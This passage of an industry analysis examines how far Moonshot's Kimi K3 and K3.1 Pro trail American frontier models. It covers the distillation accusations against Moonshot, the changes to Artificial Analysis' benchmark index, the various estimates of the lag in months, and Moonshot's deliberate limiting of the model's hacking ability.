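Zvi Mowshowitz gave a longer estimate in *On Kimi K3*, putting the gap at no less than four months and most likely six. He thought that K3's size explained much of its improvement, and noted that Moonshot had run all its benchmarks at maximum effort. He also considered Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model announced on 7 April. K3 still seemed solidly behind it in July, which already makes a gap of more than three months.

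The two estimates overlap at four to five months, and both writers thought the gap had shrunk. Before K3, UK AISI had also found a shrinking lag on cyber tasks, where recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But Mowshowitz argued that the months had become "denser", with more progress in each, so the shorter lag need not mean that Kimi was any closer in ability.

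Lambert thought K3's size might add another month to the wait for companies that wanted to adapt the model and run it themselves on a large scale. Moonshot's own service was so overloaded that the company stopped taking new subscriptions.

### The dispute over distillation

Some of the argument about K3 was over where its abilities came from. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

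On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used hundreds of accounts to target coding, data analysis, computer vision and the skills needed for agents, and later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic said it traced the campaign through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

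These claims are specific, and Anthropic was in a good position to see the traffic. But it did not publish the records, and it has a commercial and political interest in the matter. In the same post, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips. Anthropic made the accusations almost five months before K3, so they concern exchanges from before Fable 5 was on sale.

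Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made the charge against K3 on 22 July. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been trained on GPT's outputs, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

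Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers objected that nobody had shown public evidence. The Chinese government's first direct reply came from the Ministry of Commerce. According to CSET's summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

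K3 launched only 37 days after Fable 5 reached the top of the index, which limits what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Moonshot had enough time to collect examples for the last stages of training, but K3's basic abilities must come from earlier work. Older Claude models could have contributed over a longer period.

### Thompson and Lambert on how much copying helps

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* that distillation doesn't explain all of China's success but does give Chinese labs "a big advantage". He thought the advantage had grown with the importance of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Building those tasks and the means of grading them is expensive, and Thompson argued that a lab can save much of that effort by using a frontier model as the teacher.

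His remedy was to legalize distillation, at least for American companies. US makers of open models have to obey the frontier labs' terms, so they end up distilling Chinese models that may have been distilled from American ones. For example, Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own open model, Inkling.

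Lambert liked the remedy but thought Thompson had the trend backwards. He said distillation is most useful in supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model imitates worked examples. Reinforcement learning requires a huge number of attempts, and he recalled a figure of 20 to 40 million for a single run at Thinking Machines. He said that having Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 grade them all would be too slow and "insanely expensive".

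The cost may not be prohibitive. If each of 20 million attempts were 50,000 tokens long, having Sol read them all at $5 per million input tokens would cost $5 million, and Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May. The number of exchanges is a better argument. Anthropic counted 3.4 million for Moonshot, less than a fifth of what grading 20 million attempts would take, even at one exchange per attempt. If Moonshot instead collected complete examples of agent work, at 50 exchanges each, it would have had about 68,000 examples, which could be a useful set for fine-tuning.

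Another reason Lambert doubted that copying explains much is that researchers don't know how to do it well. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. The leading open set of reasoning examples still came from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and attempts to improve on that set with stronger teachers had failed. Brand added that if copying were enough, any lab could catch up by training on the outputs of GLM or K3.

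Lambert concluded that distillation had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". In February he had given it more weight, saying that constant distillation probably explained "a large portion" of how open models kept up, though he already expected it to matter less. He also said on the podcast that samples from a US model could gain a Chinese lab "a few months" in a particular field, which is a lot if the whole gap is only three to five months. Distillation could therefore account for a small part of K3's total ability but a good part of its closeness to the frontier, so Thompson and Lambert may disagree less than they seem to.

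### Telling copying from independent skill

K3's own behaviour suggests that it was trained partly on Claude's output. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten, and others noticed that its reasoning resembled Claude's, for example in ending with decisions about formatting. Mowshowitz took this as a clear sign of distillation, though "nothing close to the whole story". Brand agreed that Chinese labs use such data but pointed out that a model's style comes from supervised fine-tuning, while its strongest abilities come from reinforcement learning. A model that calls itself Claude has probably been trained on a lot of Claude's text, but its coding ability may have come from elsewhere.

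Mistakes that K3 shares with Claude would be better evidence than similar mannerisms. If K3 gave the same rare wrong answers as Claude to newly written questions, and equally capable models did not, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

The distillation theory can also be tested on subjects where the supposed teacher refuses to answer. The Decoder suggested that K3's weak cyber results fit the theory, because Anthropic's filters block advanced cyber requests and Moonshot could not have collected the answers. But K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology. Fable 5 refused most of the questions on that test, so K3 is unlikely to have learned this skill from Fable 5. K3's weak cyber results could also be due to a lack of cyber tasks in its training or weaker reasoning on long problems.

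Moonshot could measure the effect directly by training two copies of the same base model, one with Claude's outputs and one without, and comparing them on private tests. Brand doubted that anyone would publish such a study, because the authors would have to reveal how they got the data. An outside auditor could compare Anthropic's records with Moonshot's training data, if both companies agreed. Failing that, the best evidence may come from later models. If Anthropic and OpenAI block the fraudulent accounts and Kimi still keeps pace, copying cannot have been essential.

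## October to December 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro and a gap that depends on the test

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and for four days it looked almost level with the best American models. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

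On 27 October, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of the index with version 5. K3.1 Pro now scored 46, behind Gemini 4 Argon at 50 and Opus 5.5, which stayed at 58. GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, so K3.1 Pro went from two points ahead of it to 11 behind, although Moonshot had not changed the model in the meantime.

### What Moonshot had improved

The extra training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro improved some test scores far more than others. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Artificial Analysis' scores for both models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks at a command line, K3 scored 13% and K3.1 Pro scored 67%. On AutomationBench-AA, which covers work in business software, the score rose from 58% to 73%. The gains were smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, from 47% to 52%, and on the physics test CritPt, from 23% to 25%.

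Moonshot also reports that K3.1 Pro is less prone to inventing facts, a weakness of K3. The share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test fell from 23.4% to 8.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The new model costs a third less per token than K3, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 on version 5 of the index. Kimi also still produces long outputs. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model generated 150 million tokens on version 4.3.2, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. Price alone therefore gives buyers little reason to choose Kimi over Sol.

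### What changed in version 5

Artificial Analysis dropped three of the ten tests in version 4.3.2: GDPval-AA (office tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents). Losing GDPval-AA hurt Kimi's position, because Kimi's rating on that test was only 20 points below that of Opus 5.5, which means it would win about 47% of direct comparisons.

Two tests were new. FrontierCode 2.0 is Cognition's private coding test, in which a model changes real open-source software and graders judge whether a maintainer would accept the change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out at a command line.

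Artificial Analysis also revised three tests. Humanity's Last Exam became HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 of its questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. CritPt became a private set of 40 hard questions, and AA-Omniscience, the factual knowledge test, no longer includes public questions. The other four tests stayed in the index, 60% of which is now based on private questions or withheld answers.

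The published scores account for most of the 12-point gap to Opus 5.5. Each test adds its weight times the difference in scores:

| Test in version 5 | Weight | Opus 5.5 (%) | K3.1 Pro (%) | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | at most 28 | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
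| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 70 | 73 | −0.2 |
| GDP.pdf (reading professional documents) | 5% | 26 | 31 | −0.3 |

Kimi's FrontierCode figure is an upper limit, because the best open-weight score was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 28%. These six tests add up to nearly 11 points. The last point or so comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi had the highest score of any model, together with AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience.

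Kimi is therefore clearly behind only on new or revised tests. There are at least three possible reasons: Moonshot may have trained Kimi to do well on the older public tests, the new tests may involve harder agentic work, or they may cover subjects in which Kimi is weak.

### Training towards public tests

The best evidence that Moonshot trained Kimi towards public tests comes from coding. Kimi beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 67% to 64% on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, but trailed it by at least 14 points on the private FrontierCode. However, FrontierCode also gives a score of zero to any change that fails a blocking check, so Kimi may instead have trailed because it writes code that works but that a maintainer would reject.

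Test privacy can't explain the whole gap. Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond contribute 6.9 of the 12 points, and neither can be part of the 60% of the weight that is private. AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience, which are all wholly or largely private, already carry 55%, and the remaining five points are too few to include either test. K3 had also come second on AA-Briefcase in July, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Kimi does well only on questions it has seen.

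A new public test can work like a private one for a while, though, because developers have had little time to train for it. That may be true of Terminal-Bench-Science, but it is less true of HLE-Diamond, whose questions come from a collection developers have had for a long time. Kimi fell from 52% on the old version to 37% on the new one, while Opus 5.5 rose from 61% to 68%. If the cleaning removed questions with wrong official answers, a model that had memorized those answers would lose points. But knowledge questions also make up a fixed half of the new version. Even Opus 5.5 scores 20 points lower on these than on reasoning questions, and Kimi may be weaker still.

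AA-Omniscience allows a cleaner check for training on the test, because Artificial Analysis has released a new public subset and calibrated it to give the same results as the private questions. If a later Kimi model did much better on the public subset than on the private questions, and its rivals did not, training on the public questions would be the obvious explanation.

### Harder agentic work or different subjects

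Kimi leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and beats Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench-AA. Both tests require long sequences of actions, so Kimi has no general weakness in agentic work. Its worst result relative to Opus 5.5 is on HLE-Diamond, which consists of exam questions.

The subject seems to matter more. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both test models at a command line, but Kimi's score falls from 67% on the coding tasks to 34% on the scientific ones. Moonshot had found the same weakness in its own launch results, which Franzen reproduces. Kimi scored 38.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

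This fits the way Moonshot made the model, since most of a model's knowledge comes from the earlier training, which K3.1 Pro shares with K3. But the science tests don't explain the whole gap either. The two tests contribute 5.4 points, and the gap on the remaining three-quarters of the index would still be about nine points.

Kimi was 7 points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version of CritPt and is 16 behind on the new one, partly because the new score leaves out easy questions. It covers 40 of the 70 questions, as Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models solved every time. A 16-point gap on 40 questions is a difference of 6.4 questions. If Kimi and Opus 5.5 both solved all 30 of the others, the gap on the full set would be about 9 points, close to the old figure.

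### K3's fall from 57 to 44

Something similar had happened to K3, which scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in July but only 44 on version 4.3, which appeared on 7 September. The changes in that version included replacing a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and moving Terminal-Bench to version 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*.

The new Terminal-Bench, version 4.0, probably caused much of the drop in K3's index score. Mozilla gives K3 88.3% on the earlier version 2.1, half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol, though most of the scores in that comparison come from the developers. K3 scored 13% on version 4.0. If the test made up a tenth of the index, as it does now, a fall of 75 points would lower K3's index score by 7.5 points.

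The American models' scores fell too. Fable 5 scored 60 in the summer, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 on version 4.3.2. Assuming Fable 5 would have done no better than its successor, K3 trailed Fable 5 by at most nine points on the new tests, compared with three on the old ones.

K3.1 Pro came out 46 days after Terminal-Bench 4.0 joined the index and had the best score on it. If the test counts for a tenth of the index, it would account for 5.4 of the 11 points that K3.1 Pro gained over K3. Moonshot may have aimed at this kind of task or at the benchmark itself, and the scores alone can't show which. Either way, Kimi's position worsened each time the tests changed and improved once Moonshot had time to respond. Opus 5.5, by contrast, did well on FrontierCode 2.0 on the day the test was published, when nobody could have trained for it.

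### How many months behind

Estimates of the lag published during 2026 differ by more than a factor of four, but most of them do not measure K3.1 Pro:

| Measure | Date | Models covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at weights release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Cyber version of the ECI | 16 October | GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model | 6–7 months |
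| Length of tasks completed | September | open-weight models in general | 4.4 months |
| ECI | 29 May | leading open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Nine public benchmarks | spring | open-weight models in general | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | spring | open-weight models in general | 8–10 months |

Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5 to compare models from different years on one scale. K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and by 3 December Fable 5.2 led with 368.

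Two indexes made by the same company can show different gaps. Raschka finds that when K3's weights came out, the model was 95 days behind on one index and 48 days behind on the other, the Intelligence Index.

The 93-day figure may also understate the gap, because progress at the frontier had just sped up. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323, a level Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. If the two Claude models scored about the same as the open models that matched them, the frontier gained 14 points between June and September and 31 in the next three months. At the June-to-September pace, Kimi's 31-point gap would represent about six months of progress.

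Epoch AI published its four-month average in May, before K3, and the Kimi models of that period were further behind than that. K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI in January, 173 days after GPT-5 beat that score. K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro beat that score. These scores are very uncertain, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6. By 1 September, Mozilla put the best open-weight model five ECI points behind the leader, down from Epoch's average of eight.

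Mozilla's own estimate of a 4.4-month lag uses data from METR, an evaluator that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A 4.4-month lag therefore means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

The benchmark comparison from the spring is the main evidence that public tests make open models look better than they are. It divides the scores on each of 17 benchmarks into levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching each level and the first open model reaching it. Restricting the comparison to Chinese models gave nearly the same results.

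Some of the difference between the gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones may have causes other than secrecy. All three reasoning benchmarks in the collection were private, so the public and private tests also differed in subject. Testers tend to run private questions through outside hosts, which can lower an open model's score, and OpenAI had access to much of one private test, FrontierMath. All of these would make the private gap look larger than it is. The finding also predates K3, which did well on a private test.

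Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the estimate for hacking tasks. Epoch published it a week before K3.1 Pro came out and measured Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The same page reports a lag of about seven months on assembling IKEA furniture, a test of visual and spatial reasoning. A broad index can show a shorter lag than these, because strong results in coding can make up for weak ones elsewhere.

### Doubts about measuring the gap with an index

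Lambert warned in February that an average can hide one terrible result, and Kimi's scores on version 5 are a good example. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he added that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't capture well. He thinks Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks because they need to be seen as keeping up to raise money and win users. If he is right, even a fully private index would understate the gap for people who use a model as a daily assistant on constantly changing problems.

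In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue against using one set of tests for all years. They argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, because it is designed to distinguish between the models of its time and stops doing so once developers have trained for it. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), use different tests for each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. An updated DeepSeek R1 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the agentic era. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

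Their account of the cycle, in which closed models jump ahead on a new kind of task and open models then catch up, explains the October reversal well. The halving is less convincing because it rests on three eras, and the latest figure depends on the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own tests, and open models needed six months to match it. The method also measures the time taken to match the first model of an era, and by then the leading companies have released better ones. K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 but scored almost eight ECI points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which was released three days later.

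SemiAnalysis's staff prefer Fable 5 to K3 for daily work, although the firm gives K3 a higher composite score. They attribute this difference partly to Anthropic's better software around Fable 5 and partly to the limits of public benchmarks.

All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Mythos could have finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5 went on sale. If Anthropic held back Fable 5.1 for as long, K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December would be 207 days instead of 93. But Moonshot also needs time to test and release its models, so a fair comparison of the labs would subtract Moonshot's delay.

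### Deliberately weaker hacking skills

Moonshot says it limited K3.1 Pro's ability to attack software. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the practice tasks but kept general coding. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Chinese government had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before.

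On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a similar version without the restrictions solved 90.5%. K3 had solved 33.3%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the unrestricted version's improvement over K3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on the same test, at 85.7%. On Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, however, K3.1 Pro scored 64% (up from 41% for K3) and DeepSeek scored 57%.

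This makes future cyber comparisons harder to interpret. In July, the British and American institutes tested US models with their safeguards off. Comparing those results with the same test on K3.1 Pro would overstate how far behind Moonshot is technically, because Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's cyber skills. The test would still be a reasonable guide to what an attacker could do with the downloaded model, unless further training restored the missing skills.

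### Chip limits and the next release

US limits on chips could affect the next Kimi model more than they affected this one. Moonshot AI says that each increase in computing power for the later stages of training brings "stable, predictable returns", so it has a lot to lose from a chip shortage. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, stricter enforcement could take away computing power that Moonshot already relies on.

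Lambert expected Chinese open-weight labs to run into funding difficulties as early as late 2026, and thought these would show up in their models three to nine months later.

A delay in Moonshot's next release would quickly increase the lag. K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3 and was 52 days behind on the Progress Index at launch. If Moonshot took twice as long to release its next model, the lag would reach about 250 days, or eight months, before that model appeared.
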